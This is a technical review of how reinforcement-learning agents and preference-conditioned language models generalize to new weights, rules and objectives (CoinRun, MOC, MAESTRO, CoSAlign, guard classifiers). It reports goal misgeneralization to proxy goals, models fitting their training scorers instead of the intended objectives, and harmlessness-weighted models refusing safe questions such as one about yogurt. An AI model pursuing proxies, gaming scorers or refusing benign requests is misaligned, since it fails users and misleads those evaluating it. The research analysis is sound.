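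The score was the agent's hypervolume divided by that of the best known solutions for the same environment, after rescaling the objectives, so 1 is optimal. The best algorithm in each domain scored 0.66 for landing a spacecraft, 0.56 for a hopping robot, 0.41 for a humanoid, 0.37 for a grid with lava, 0.28 for a running robot and 0.07 for Super Mario. In the lava grid, an agent trained on a single layout took optimal routes at three weightings, while one trained on many layouts wandered almost at random.

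Unseen conditions explain only part of these low scores. Most of the test settings lay within the range used in training, so the agents also had trouble learning many environments at once. One likely cause is that some algorithms keep their best policies from all environments in a single archive, where policies that earn high rewards in easy environments displace the ones needed for hard environments.

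In the Super Mario domain, Teoh and colleagues did hold out a complete stage. It shared a combination of visual features with three training stages, so it tested recombination. The agents' scores on it were negligible, and Teoh and colleagues conclude that the agents had memorized stages. However, the best score in the whole domain was only 0.07, so the agents had little skill to transfer.

The hopping robot's results are more relevant to preferences. The researchers scored the multi-objective agents on the robot's original reward, which mainly favours forward speed. Weights that emphasized speed scored best on normal ground, but weights that balanced speed against an upright posture scored best on a slippery floor. A user who wants the same thing in a new situation may therefore need different weights, and may get worse results by reusing the old ones.

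### Goal misgeneralization in CoinRun

The agents discussed so far mostly failed by doing a task badly. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) describes a different failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but uses them to pursue a goal other than the intended one. This can happen when a simpler goal, or proxy, earned nearly the same reward in training.

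The main example is CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to a coin. The agent was trained on 100,000 generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, so "get the coin" and "go right" led to the same behaviour.

The test levels had the coin in a random place that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It had learned to play well from a hundred thousand different levels, but none of them had separated getting the coin from reaching the end.

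Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents, placing the coin randomly in some of the training levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and higher percentages reduced it further. They also calculated how often an agent that couldn't see the coin would run into it by accident. Even the agent trained without any randomly placed coins reached the coin more often than that, so it had not ignored the coin completely.

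The network's two parts had learned different proxies. The critic, which estimates future reward, gave high values to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. The actor, which chooses the moves, ran through the end wall in all 114 trials when the researchers made it passable, even though the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. So a correct value estimate would not guarantee correct behaviour.

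Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where the cheese was always in the same corner, and it learned to go to that corner. They gradually enlarged the area in which the cheese could appear, and the agent kept relying on location until that area was quite large. In another maze, the target during training was a yellow line. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, the agent chose the gem 89% of the time. The training reward gave it no reason to prefer colour over shape, so the preference must have come from the network's tendencies.

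### Training against the worst case

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, explain why ordinary training allows this failure. They call a level "distinguishing" if an agent can lose reward by pursuing the proxy there. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels are distinguishing. An agent that pursues the proxy perfectly loses at most 1 on these levels and nothing on the others, so its average return is within α of the best possible. In practice, training stops at an agent whose average return is within some small ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, that agent may pursue the proxy. If it does, a share β of the levels it meets after training are distinguishing, and it loses more than C on each of those, then it loses more than βC on average.

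Their alternative is minimax regret, in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret, its shortfall from the optimal return, is highest. In their setting the agent can see which level it is in, so some policy is optimal on every level and has zero regret. An agent whose maximum regret is within ε of that policy's has regret of at most ε on each level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose, and it requires the reward to be correct on them.

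The experiments used three grid worlds, with distinguishing levels making up between 0.001% and 10% of the underlying training distribution. In the first, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests, and keys are normally scarce. Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels learned the intended goal only when distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the distribution in the first and third worlds and 1% in the second. The 2% that was enough in CoinRun is therefore not a general threshold.

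The regret-based methods store high-regret levels and train on them repeatedly. In the corner world, all of them learned the intended goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest combination could also edit stored levels, and it calculated each level's best achievable return exactly. It learned the intended goal in all three worlds, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

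The methods fell short of the theorem's guarantee when they had less help. Each of the weaker methods failed once distinguishing levels became rare enough, because an adversary cannot store a kind of level it never encounters. Calculating the best possible return on a level required a solver written for these worlds. Without one, the methods used the highest return seen so far on that level. In the world of keys and chests, the agent rarely did well on a distinguishing level by chance, so this estimate was too low and made the regret look small. The level-editing method then did worse than ordinary training.

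### What plausibly carries over to language models

The argument about rare distinguishing levels applies to any model trained for a high average score, including a language model. Suppose every request for brevity in the preference data accompanied a casual question. A model could then learn to write casually when asked to be brief, and its answers to casual questions would still look right. The error would appear only when a user asked for, say, a brief formal letter. Adding some training examples that request brevity in formal writing should help, as randomly placed coins did, though the number needed probably varies.

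The limits of target returns apply more directly to language models. Rewards-in-Context trains a language model on scored responses much as a Decision Transformer is trained on recorded returns, so it is likewise unclear what happens when a user asks for a combination of scores that no response in the data received.

The robot arm's success rates are a poor guide to whether language models generalize to unseen preferences. The arm's goals were coordinates, so one rule for moving towards a target could work on both sides of the table, but no comparable rule leads from "polite" to "legally precise".

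Language models have an advantage that these agents lacked, which is pretraining on text. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention work by Starace (2023) on giving agents written task descriptions to encourage the intended goal. But for an agent that learns language from scratch, the instruction "get the coin" would be as ambiguous as the coin, because in training it could also mean "go right". A language model's pretraining includes many texts that are brief but not casual, or casual but not brief, so the model is less likely to confuse the two. Pretraining probably helps less with numerical weights, since ordinary text rarely shows how an email that is 70% brief differs from one that is 80% brief.

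## Language models trained on numerical preference weights

Researchers have given language models numerical preferences both as text in the prompt and as direct adjustments to the parameters. They have trained the models either by having them imitate responses that reward models had already scored or by using reinforcement learning on the language models' own responses. Most experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters or fewer, and even the two papers from 2026 tested no model newer than Qwen2.5-7B, which came out in 2024.

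### Target scores in the prompt

Rewards-in-Context has three stages. In the first, the model learns to imitate scored responses, as described earlier. Yang, Pan and colleagues rescaled each reward model's scores for this stage to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Bad responses are useful here because the model learns from them what a low score means.

The second stage adds responses near the Pareto front. Each new prompt specifies the highest score on every objective except one, and a random score on that one. Reward models score the model's responses, and only those in the top 30% on at least one objective enter the training data. The original data goes through the same filter, and the model trains on both sets.

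The third stage converts the user's weights into target scores. The obvious rule turns a weight of 50% into a score halfway up the range. Yang, Pan and colleagues found that their own rule worked better, presumably because a model asked for two middling scores produces a middling response.

With two rounds of the second stage, the method took 153 GPU hours, compared with 1,477 for reinforcement learning on five separate weightings. But it trains the model to imitate its training data accurately rather than to maximize scores, so the model improves on the original data only when it happens to write better responses that pass the filter.

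### Weights in the parameters

An earlier method, Rewarded Soups, trains a separate model for each objective and then averages their parameters in proportion to the user's weights. It does no training at intermediate weightings. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues (2024), in *Conditioned Language Policy*, kept the averaging but made it part of training. Their model holds several copies of some or all of its parameters, one copy per objective. At each training step, the program does the following:

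1. It draws random weights and averages the copies in those proportions to form one working model.
2. The working model answers a prompt.
3. Reward models score the answer, and the program takes the weighted sum, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model.
4. The program adjusts the parameters, including every copy, to make high-scoring answers more likely.

The copies therefore learn to work well when mixed. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues illustrate the benefit with three possible outputs, much like the blunt, gracious and tactful emails. Mixing the output probabilities of the two specialist models cannot produce the compromise output, because neither model ever produces it. In a small experiment, Rewarded Soups also failed to produce it, while their method succeeded. On news summaries with three objectives, their method beat Rewarded Soups at the intermediate weightings,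 but Rewarded Soups was better at the extremes, where it uses a specialist model.

Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, insert the preference vector itself into the parameters. They start from low-rank adaptation, a common way to fine-tune a model cheaply. It leaves each large weight matrix W₀ unchanged and adds a small trainable correction, which Panacea writes as

W = W₀ + UΣVᵀ.

The matrix Σ has numbers only on its diagonal, and each number sets the strength of one direction of change. Some of these numbers are learned in training. The others are the user's preference weights, multiplied by a scale learned for each matrix. With 75% on brevity and 25% on politeness, the direction for brevity is three times as strong as the one for politeness in every adapted matrix. The scale is necessary because the learned numbers were mostly between 0.00001 and 0.01, far smaller than typical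 preference weights.

Both of these methods have an advantage for interpolation because a weight of 0.45 produces parameters close to those for 0.50, whereas a model that reads the weights as text has to learn that the two numbers are close. A small change in parameters can still change the model's response abruptly.

Panacea draws a random preference vector for each batch of training data. It can maximize the weighted sum, or it can use the Tchebycheff objective, which maximizes the smallest of the terms

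λᵢ(Jᵢ − zᵢ),

where λᵢ is the weight on objective i, Jᵢ is the model's average performance on it, and zᵢ is a target at least as high as the best achievable performance. In the earlier table of four landlord emails, the best score on each objective is 9. At equal weights, the smallest term is 0.5 × (2 − 9) = −3.5 for the blunt draft and 0.5 × (5 − 9) = −2 for the middling one, so the middling draft wins. A model that alternated between the blunt and gracious drafts would do better still, at −1.75, because J is an average over many responses.

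Zhong and colleagues prove that their method recovers the whole Pareto front under two assumptions, which they describe as easy to satisfy. The first is that the network can represent every possible distribution over responses, and the second is that it can reach the maximum of the training objective at every preference vector. The second assumption includes vectors never seen in training, so, as with the worst-case guarantee discussed earlier, the proof assumes most of what a user would want to know.

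### Weights in the prompt

The remaining methods write the weights into the prompt, which leaves the model's architecture unchanged but requires the model to learn what the numbers mean. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues tried this as a comparison, using T5, a family of small language models. The 60-million-parameter model's scores were the same at every weighting, while the 770-million-parameter model's scores varied much more. The prompted model began to respond to the weights after about 60,000 training steps, while the one with averaged parameters did so within 10,000.

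In *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) gave a model prompts paired with preference weights and had it write two responses to each. They treated the response with the higher weighted score as preferred, then trained the model on the pair with direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. They report that this method, MO-ODPO, achieves a better Pareto front than existing methods and gives excellent control over the trade-off between objectives.

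Lee, Cho and Park could not reproduce that control. Their version's scores stayed bunched together across the weightings, and more passes over the data raised them slightly but did not spread them out. They explain that this can happen because DPO uses only which response won. If one email scores 6 for brevity and 5 for politeness and the other scores 4 and 3, the first wins at every weighting, and the model learns nothing about the weights from that pair. To learn about them, the model must already write pairs of responses in which each is better on one attribute. Lee, Cho and Park attribute the collapse to their own setup, because they fine-tuned small adapters on Llama-2-7B, whereas Gupta and colleagues trained all the parameters of a larger model for longer. The T5 results support that explanation.

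MOC, short for Multi-Objective Control, is the method that He, Yang and colleagues trained on eleven weightings. It uses PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to pursue two aims at once. One is a high weighted sum of rewards. The other is to keep the average scores close to the preference vector, and a penalty applies when the mean squared difference exceeds 0.1. Before comparing the two, MOC rescales each score to

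(score − running mean) / (2 × running standard deviation) + 1.

An average response scores 1, and a score of 0.5 is one standard deviation below average. With equal weights, the penalty alone would pull both scores down to 0.5. The penalty controls the balance between the scores, and only the weighted sum pushes them up.

The two aims can require opposite changes to the parameters. MOC therefore chooses a coefficient for each aim so that the two sum to 1 and the combined update is as small as possible. A result from 2009 shows that this update either improves both aims or is zero. MOC approximates the calculation because the exact version would take too much compute for a language model.

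He, Yang and colleagues measured control with Kendall's tau. For every pair of test weightings, one checks whether the model's scores put the two in the same order as the weights do. Then

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs,

so 1 is a perfect ordering, 0 is no relation, and −1 is a complete reversal. They order the results by the balance between the two scores, measured as an angle from a fixed reference point. They also report hypervolume, the size of the region that the model's results cover, again measured from a reference point.

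Both aims were necessary in a test on Qwen2.5-7B. The full method had a tau of 0.96 and a hypervolume of 10.9. Training on the weighted sum alone reduced these to 0.56 and 6.3, and training on the penalty alone reduced them to 0.02 and 1.9. Surprisingly, the penalty alone gave no control, although control is its purpose.

### MOC on new weights

He, Yang and colleagues then tested MOC on weights outside its training set, using Llama-2-7B. They drew four random sets of whole percentages from 1 to 100 for the first objective and gave the rest to the second. They tested each set on two pairs of objectives, harmless–helpful and humorous–helpful. MOC's tau was 1.00 in all eight cases, while that of Rewards-in-Context ranged from 0.6 to 1.0.

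These values come in steps of 0.2, which suggests five weightings per set. Five results in random order would match the weights perfectly once in 120 tries, so chance cannot explain eight perfect scores. MOC responds to the new weights in the right direction.

The new weightings were very close to the old ones, though, because every weighting of two objectives is within 0.05 of a trained one. Some may not have been new at all, since the paper's examples of unseen weightings include 60% harmless and 40% helpful, which was in the training set. He, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the test measures interpolation, but they also write that MOC copes with new preferences "even when they significantly differ" from the trained ones, a claim this experiment cannot support.

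A model that rounds every weight to the nearest trained one could also get a perfect tau. It would treat 43% as 40% and 84% as 80%, and would get the order right in any set where no two weights round to the same value. Comparing 71% with 74% would be a harder test because both round to 70%. The earlier distance bound shows that this rounding would do little harm in practice if the model is close to optimal at the trained weights.

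For harmless–helpful, MOC's hypervolumes on the new weightings were 13.3 to 15.6, compared with 9.3 to 10.4 for Rewards-in-Context. He, Yang and colleagues warn against comparing these hypervolumes with those for trained weightings. The results therefore show that MOC outperforms Rewards-in-Context on new weightings, but not whether MOC does worse on them than on the weightings it was trained on.

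Control was weaker with three objectives. Across eleven weightings, including the extremes, even splits and a few uneven mixtures, tau was 0.83 for harmlessness, 0.65 for humour and 0.51 for helpfulness, averaging 0.66. Rewards-in-Context averaged 0.33. Even an optimal model would not necessarily score 1, because the best level of helpfulness at a given weight can depend on how the remaining weight is split between harmlessness and humour.

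### Choosing the training weights with an adversary

MAESTRO is the worst-case method of Lee, Cho and Park, in which an adversary chooses the training weights. The adversary is a Dirichlet distribution with one parameter α for each objective, and it changes along with the model:

1. All the parameters start at 1, so every preference vector is equally likely.
2. The program takes eight prompts and draws weights for each from the current distribution. The current model answers them, and reward models score the answers.
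3. For each objective, the program replaces an answer's score with a number between 0 and 1, roughly the share of the other seven answers that it beats. The weighted sum of these numbers is R. This step stops an objective with large raw scores from dominating the comparison.
4. For each objective, the program averages (R − mean R) × (log w − expected log w), where w is the weight on that objective. The result, g, is negative if answers with a heavy weight on the objective tended to do badly.
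5. The program multiplies α by exp(−ηg), where η is a small step size, normally 0.1. A negative g increases α, so heavy weights on that objective become more common.
6. The program draws weights from the updated distribution for 64 new prompts, the model answers, and PPO adjusts the model to raise the weighted sum of the raw rewards. The loop then returns to step 2.

Suppose the model writes poor answers whenever humour has most of the weight. Step 4 gives humour a negative g, step 5 raises its α, and step 6 trains on more prompts that emphasize humour. The parameters for both objectives can also rise together, which concentrates the draws around equal weights. Lee, Cho and Park observed that weighted scores were lowest near the middle of the range, and that the adversary concentrated on the conflicts there instead of drifting to an extreme.

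To test whether a fixed distribution would do as well, they trained the same model with three fixed distributions on HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations with an AI assistant. Setting both parameters to 5 concentrates the draws around equal weights, so one objective gets more than 90% of the weight in only about 0.2% of draws. That share rises to 20% when both parameters are 1, and to about 41% when both are 0.5.

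The distribution concentrated in the middle was the best of the three for harmless–helpful but the worst for humorous–helpful, where its Pareto front collapsed. Using the distribution that favours the extremes restored the front. MAESTRO matched or beat all three distributions on both pairs.

This comparison is better evidence about generalization than MOC's random weightings. A model that rarely trained on weights near the extremes still covered a wide range of scores on one pair of objectives, but the same training schedule failed on the other pair. How far a model generalizes from balanced weights to extreme ones therefore depends on the objectives, and nobody knows in advance how far that will be. Other methods are also sensitive to how training weights are drawn. Wang, Kidambi and colleagues found that drawing weights nearer the extremes could widen the range of a model's scores, sometimes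 with slightly worse scores overall. Lee, Cho and Park report that the best sampling parameter for MO-ODPO was 1.0 on one benchmark and 0.7 on another.

### How well MAESTRO serves its worst preference

Lee, Cho and Park tested each method at eleven weightings, from one extreme to the other. Two of their measures show how unevenly a model performs across these weightings. The minimum scalarized return is the model's lowest weighted score, and the preference gap is the difference between its highest and lowest weighted scores. The results below are for harmless–helpful on BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions, and are averaged over five training runs. Bone Soups is a variant of Rewarded Soups that trains its models on skewed mixtures of the objectives before averaging them.

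| Method | Hypervolume | Minimum scalarized return | Preference gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards-in-Context | 6.60 | 0.024 | 2.16 |
| Panacea | 7.72 | 0.315 | 1.25 |
| Rewarded Soups | 8.79 | 0.293 | 2.03 |
| Bone Soups | 9.48 | 0.407 | 2.00 |
| MAESTRO | 10.59 | 0.760 | 1.16 |

MAESTRO's lowest score across preferences was much higher than any rival's. On humorous–helpful, its minimum was 1.084, and the next best was 0.665. Panacea's gap was nearly as small as MAESTRO's, but its minimum was less than half as high. A small gap is therefore a good result only alongside a high minimum, because a model that ignores the weights can also have a small gap.

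The advantage disappeared on summaries of Reddit posts, where the objectives were summary quality and faithfulness to the post. MAESTRO's minimum was −0.282, compared with −0.184 for Bone Soups and −0.244 for Rewards-in-Context.

Comparisons of this kind favour the method that the researchers know best. Lee, Cho and Park had to write their own version of Panacea, and they left out one step of Bone Soups because its published code tuned that step on data overlapping the training set. Rewards-in-Context comes last in the table, although Yang, Pan and colleagues had found it better than Rewarded Soups, as did He, Yang and colleagues on HH-RLHF. The evidence that adversarial training helps is stronger where Lee, Cho and Park changed only MAESTRO's distribution of preference weights.

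### Transfer to an objective outside training

Lee, Cho and Park also changed the objectives without retraining, which is a stronger test than new weights on familiar objectives. They took a model trained on harmless–helpful, replaced the objectives in its prompt with humorous–helpful, and varied the weights as before. They also did the reverse. For comparison, they gave the same prompts to the version of the model from before reinforcement learning, and its answers barely changed with the weights. The trained model's scores covered a range four to five times as wide and traced most of a Pareto front.

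Lee, Cho and Park conclude that MAESTRO learns to follow preferences stated in the prompt, whatever the objectives. However, the two pairs of objectives share helpfulness, so only one objective was new in each direction of transfer. The model had already learned to adjust to changes in the weight on helpfulness.

That knowledge might have been nearly enough. The prompt describes helpfulness as a thorough, detailed response and humour partly as being brief and casual. The humour scorer also rates short, casual replies higher than long explanations. A model that had learned only to be less thorough when the weight on helpfulness fell would therefore earn higher humour scores without being any funnier. Two entirely new objectives, neither closely tied to length, would be a much stronger test.

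The written descriptions probably contribute too, by helping the model work out what each objective is, since the percentages specify only how much of it to provide. When Lee, Cho and Park trained a model with the percentages but no descriptions, its front covered less of the extremes, even for the objectives used in training.

### Scorers not used in training

Nearly all the scores above come from the same reward models used to train these systems. A model could learn to score highly with a particular reward model without becoming more harmless or more helpful. To check for this, Lee, Cho and Park rescored each method's existing harmless–helpful answers with different reward models for the same two objectives.

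MAESTRO still had the best front on both BeaverTails and HH-RLHF. Rewards-in-Context fell far behind the methods that use reinforcement learning. Lee, Cho and Park suggest that Rewards-in-Context had fitted the original scorers instead of the objectives behind them, since it is trained only to match responses to those scorers' numbers. Such a model learns a harmlessness target of 1.3 as the kind of response that one particular scorer rated 1.3.

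Wang, Kidambi and colleagues made a similar check by having Gemini 1.0 Ultra, a Google model, compare summaries written at weights of 80% and 20%. Gemini chose summaries from their two best versions over the prompted model's by margins of 12 and 17 percentage points, so the two versions' advantage did not depend entirely on the training scorers.

The new scorers also exposed a fault in the harmlessness scorer used in training. With heavy weights on harmlessness, models trained on HH-RLHF refused safe questions, such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The training scorer rewarded these refusals, but the new one penalized them. The fault affected every method. Under the new scorers, answers in the harmlessness-heavy half of the range got worse on both objectives. BeaverTails did not have this problem, because refusing is the right response to most of its questions.

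A refusal to discuss yogurt counts as good preference-following under the training scorer, because the user asked for more harmlessness and the harmlessness score rose. He, Yang and colleagues trained MOC on the same prompts with the same harmlessness scorer, which they also used to test it on new weights. Their published examples include sensible answers at high harmlessness, such as the real name of the comic-book hero Green Arrow at a weight of 91%. But when a user asked which superpower the model would not want, the answer at equal weights was "Which superhero would you rather be?" A tau of 1.00 does not rule out answers like this, because it reflects only the order of the scores.

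### When different weights produce the same answer

For one pair of objectives, MAESTRO wrote nearly identical summaries at every weighting. The objectives were faithfulness to the post and the score from a general-purpose reward model.

Lee, Cho and Park attribute this to how little the objectives conflict. They measured how often two scorers agree on which of two responses is better, where chance agreement is 50%. The harmless and helpful scorers agreed 26% of the time, so an answer that improves on one objective usually gets worse on the other. Agreement was 36% to 38% for humorous and helpful, and about 44% for this summary pair, which is close to chance. If a single summary can do well on both objectives, it is close to the best answer at every weighting, and an adversary searching for badly served preferences finds few.

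They support this explanation by showing that separate models, each trained on a single weighting, also produced very similar scores. The reproduction of MO-ODPO had the same problem on harmless–helpful, but there the other methods, starting from the same model, produced widely different answers, so the problem came from the conditioned model.

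## Language models trained on written preferences and rules

A written preference can describe an objective that no training example mentioned, while a numerical weight adjusts an objective the developer has already chosen. Researchers can therefore test written preferences that differ from training much more than a weight of 43% differs from one of 40%. Three studies from 2024 developed the approach, all using models that are now old. Much of the later evidence comes from classifiers that take a written policy as input and predict whether a conversation breaks it.

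### New system messages in familiar categories

Janus is the 7-billion-parameter model that Lee, Park and colleagues trained on 197,000 system messages. They began with four dimensions of preference: style, background knowledge, informativeness and harmlessness. Within these they wrote 18 subdimensions, such as conciseness and tone, and 107 specific values, such as simple language. GPT-4 Turbo then did three jobs for each of 66,000 instructions:

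1. It read some of the handwritten values as examples and wrote three new sets of preferences to suit the instruction, covering all four dimensions.
2. It turned each set into a system message.
3. It wrote a response that was meant to follow the message.

Janus learned to imitate those responses. To test it, the researchers took 315 instructions that were not in the training data and had GPT-4 Turbo write three new system messages for each. They removed 24 poor cases, which left 921. Human judges compared Janus's responses with those of other models. Janus won or tied 75.2% of the comparisons with Mistral 7B Instruct, a chat model built on the same base model, 72.4% with GPT-3.5 Turbo and 66.4% with GPT-4. A tie counted only if both responses were good.

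To check that the test messages were new, Lee, Park and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which scores from 0 to 1 how much two texts share the same words in the same order. The overlap between training and test messages averaged 0.17 and never exceeded 0.28, while preferences written for the same training instruction had an average overlap of 0.21. The test messages are therefore not copies, but they could still express the same preferences in different words. "Keep it short" and "Be concise", for example, have an overlap of 0. Since the same model wrote both sets of messages under the same four dimensions, a typical test message probably applies familiar kinds of preference to a new topic. The test is good evidence of generalization to new wording and recombined preferences, but it contains no preference from outside the four dimensions.

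The win rates also mix preference-following with general quality. In a separate comparison, where GPT-4 Turbo scored responses from 1 to 5, a version of Janus trained on ordinary helpful responses scored 3.88. Training on the tailored responses without the system messages raised this to 4.01, and including the messages raised it to 4.17. Nearly half of the improvement thus came from training on better responses, without any stated preferences. Without the system messages at test time, Janus scored only slightly lower, although the scoring guides still included fit with those messages as a criterion.

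Janus does vary its answers with the system message. Given the same instruction with three different system messages, it produced responses with an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.26 for Mistral 7B Instruct and 0.28 for GPT-4 Turbo. This doesn't show that the responses differed in the ways the messages requested. Human annotators found that 23.7% of the test's reference answers, which GPT-4 Turbo wrote, followed the instruction but not the system message. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote Janus's training responses through a similar process, so many of them probably have the same fault.

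Lee, Park and colleagues also trained a reward model that takes the system message as input, so that one model can score responses for many objectives. For each instruction, they picked one system message and treated the response written for it as preferred and a response written for another message as rejected. Both responses are competent, so the reward model has to use the message to tell them apart. Using the reward model to choose the best of 64 responses from Janus raised the average score on the 921 test messages from 4.14 to 4.28. An earlier version of the reward model gave high scores to responses that simply paraphrased the system message. Further training on ordinary comparisons of helpfulness prevented this.

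### Safety rules about withheld categories

Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, tested more novel rules by keeping whole categories of content out of training. Their method, CoSAlign, trains a model to follow rules in the system prompt about which risky content is allowed. A video game company, for example, might allow violence.

They defined eight risk categories, which gives 256 possible sets of allowed categories, and wrote ten templates to turn each set into text. They paired every training prompt with four sets of rules, so that the same request was acceptable under some rules and unacceptable under others. GPT-4o and a version of it with the safety training removed generated the candidate responses.

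Each response then received a small penalty for each allowed risk it contained, a medium one for failing to answer, and a large one for each forbidden risk. If the rules allow violence but forbid revealing private information, a violent scene ranks above a refusal, which ranks above a scene that includes someone's home address. The researchers built 122,000 preference pairs from these rankings and trained models on them, first by imitation and then with DPO. They withheld the categories of weapons, drugs and sexual content.

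Their test score is the average over all prompts of

h × f,

where h is the helpfulness of the response, from 0 to 1, and f is +1 if it obeys the rules and −1 if it breaks them. A response with a helpfulness of 0.8 therefore adds 0.8 or subtracts 0.8. A refusal has no helpfulness and counts as 0, so a model that refuses everything scores 0. Some test prompts ask only for forbidden content, which keeps even a very good model well short of 1.

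The main test has 3,200 prompts and eight sets of rules, three of which cover the withheld categories. GPT-4o judges the responses. The table gives the score on familiar rules, then the score on unseen ones. All the models are versions of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024: the standard chat version, one trained only by imitation, and one with its safety training removed. The filter substitutes a refusal for any response it classifies as breaking the rules.

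| Method | Standard | Imitation only | Safety removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules in the prompt | 0.182 → 0.091 | 0.165 → 0.108 | −0.094 → −0.120 |
| Rules and five examples | 0.217 → 0.141 | 0.215 → 0.152 | −0.059 → −0.082 |
| Rules, model filters itself | 0.171 → 0.095 | 0.164 → 0.113 | −0.094 → −0.120 |
| Rules, GPT-4o filters | 0.201 → 0.119 | 0.306 → 0.230 | 0.080 → 0.051 |
| CoSAlign, first stage only | 0.238 → 0.189 | | |
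| CoSAlign | 0.408 → 0.293 | 0.352 → 0.236 | |
| CoSAlign, model filters itself | 0.368 → 0.274 | | |
| CoSAlign, GPT-4o filters | 0.454 → 0.364 | | |

CoSAlign's score on the standard model drops by 0.115 on unseen rules. At least part of this drop comes from the unseen rules or their prompts being harder, since the untrained models also do worse on them. The share of the training gain that carries over is a fairer measure of generalization. CoSAlign adds 0.226 to the standard model's score with rules in the prompt on familiar rules and 0.202 on unseen rules, so 89% of the gain carries over. For the imitation-only model, 68% does. Zhang and colleagues also ran the first stage of training on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, where 78% and 76% of the gain carried over.

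Some of this benefit comes from the trained model refusing less often. On unseen rules, the share of responses that were both helpful and compliant rose from 14.7% to 42.8%, while the share that were helpful but broke the rules rose from 2.9% to 8.0%. Willingness to answer can't explain the whole result, because the model without safety training answers freely and has a negative score, so the trained model must be using the rules to some extent. However, the unseen rules have the same form as the training rules and differ only in the category they name.

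A second test, CoSApien, has more realistic rules. Two professional red-teamers drafted its scenarios, and the final set has five, with 40 prompts each. In one, a game company allows blood and dead bodies but forbids severed limbs, a distinction that cannot be expressed by allowing or banning whole categories of content. In human evaluation, CoSAlign scored 0.597, with 77% of its responses helpful and compliant and 8% helpful but breaking the rules. The imitation-only model with five examples scored 0.363, and 23.5% of its responses were helpful but broke the rules. Even after human annotators filtered out all of its violations, that model scored only 0.580.

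CoSAlign was given rules that forbid alcohol, written for a publisher in Arab and Islamic regions. When asked for a story about opening a bar, it wrote about a bar that serves juice, coffee and tea. It had more trouble with prompts that mixed allowed and forbidden requests, though only 21 of the 200 prompts were of this kind. CoSAlign started from the standard chat model, while the methods it was compared with started from the imitation-only one, so the gap in scores cannot be attributed to training alone.

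### Objectives added after training

MetaAligner is a model that rewrites another model's answers to improve them on listed objectives. It learns from pairs of answers to the same question, labelled with which answer is better on each objective. In one pair, the user asks which Asian country the assistant likes. The first answer praises the culture and history of Thailand and Japan, and scores higher for helpfulness and harmlessness. The second suggests two cities because one of them is "just a cool place to visit", and scores higher for humour.

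This pair supplies two training examples. The model learns to turn the second answer into the first when the prompt lists helpfulness and harmlessness, and the first into the second when it lists humour. It therefore can't rely on one fixed standard for a better answer. Each objective has a one-sentence description, and a user requests a new objective by adding a description of it.

*MetaAligner* reports a test with six new objectives: specificity, factuality, readability, fairness, avoiding repetition and conciseness. The model had trained on instruction following, helpfulness, honesty and truthfulness. It rewrote Llama-2-Chat-70B's answers to 2,700 questions, and GPT-4 compared each result with a reference answer on one objective at a time. Adding an objective to the prompt raised the 7-billion-parameter version's win rate on that objective by 25 percentage points for specificity, 17.5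 for readability and 14.5 for factuality. The average win rate on the six new objectives was 48.5% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 61.25% for the 13-billion-parameter version.

Descriptions of the new objectives were added to the prompt one at a time, and the win rate on each objective jumped when its description was added. This is the best evidence that the model used the new text, since a general improvement in quality would not depend on which objective was described. The larger claim, that the method can align answers to objectives absent from training, needs several qualifications.

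Some of the new objectives differed little from the trained ones. Factuality was described as making correct statements without hallucinations, while the trained objectives of honesty and truthfulness were described as telling no lies and giving the full truth. The prompt also always included the four trained objectives, so the test does not show what happens when a user wants only the new one. The test also did not include a request for the opposite quality, such as a less readable text for specialists, which would have shown whether the model was following the description or just writing better answers in general.

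Adding fairness also made answers from the two larger versions less readable and less factual. GPT-4 both labeled the preferences in the training data and judged the test, so MetaAligner may have learned to produce answers that GPT-4 tends to rate highly. Conciseness, one of the objectives on which the smaller versions did badly, would have been easy to check by counting words.

### Classifiers that read a policy

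A guard model checks the messages that another model receives from users or sends back to them. Traditional guards are trained on thousands of examples labelled as safe or unsafe. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that these guards are not given the policy behind the labels and must be retrained when the policy changes. Newer guards receive the policy along with the conversation. The policy serves as a preference specification, and the same conversation can be acceptable under one policy but violate another. Every case has a correct answer, so generalization is easier to score than in free writing.

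For *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) wrote roughly 500 rules, such as bans on offering discounts or discussing religion, and used language models to expand them to 5,000. They combined these into 40,000 policies and used language models to generate matching conversations. Their test set, DynaBench, has 543 handcrafted cases and shares no rules with the training data. Its policies are also longer, with a median of 10 rules compared with 4 in training. Some cases require counting. For example, a chatbot might have to wait until a user has said "representative" four times before transferring them to a human.

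The 8-billion-parameter DynaGuard had an F1 score of 73.1 out of 100, compared with 60.7 for Qwen3-8B, the model it started from, and 70.1 for GPT-4o mini. F1 is high only if a guard catches most violations and raises few false alarms. Guards built around standard lists of harms did far worse. WildGuard scored 20.9, and LlamaGuard 3 scored 13.1 even though it accepts user-defined categories.

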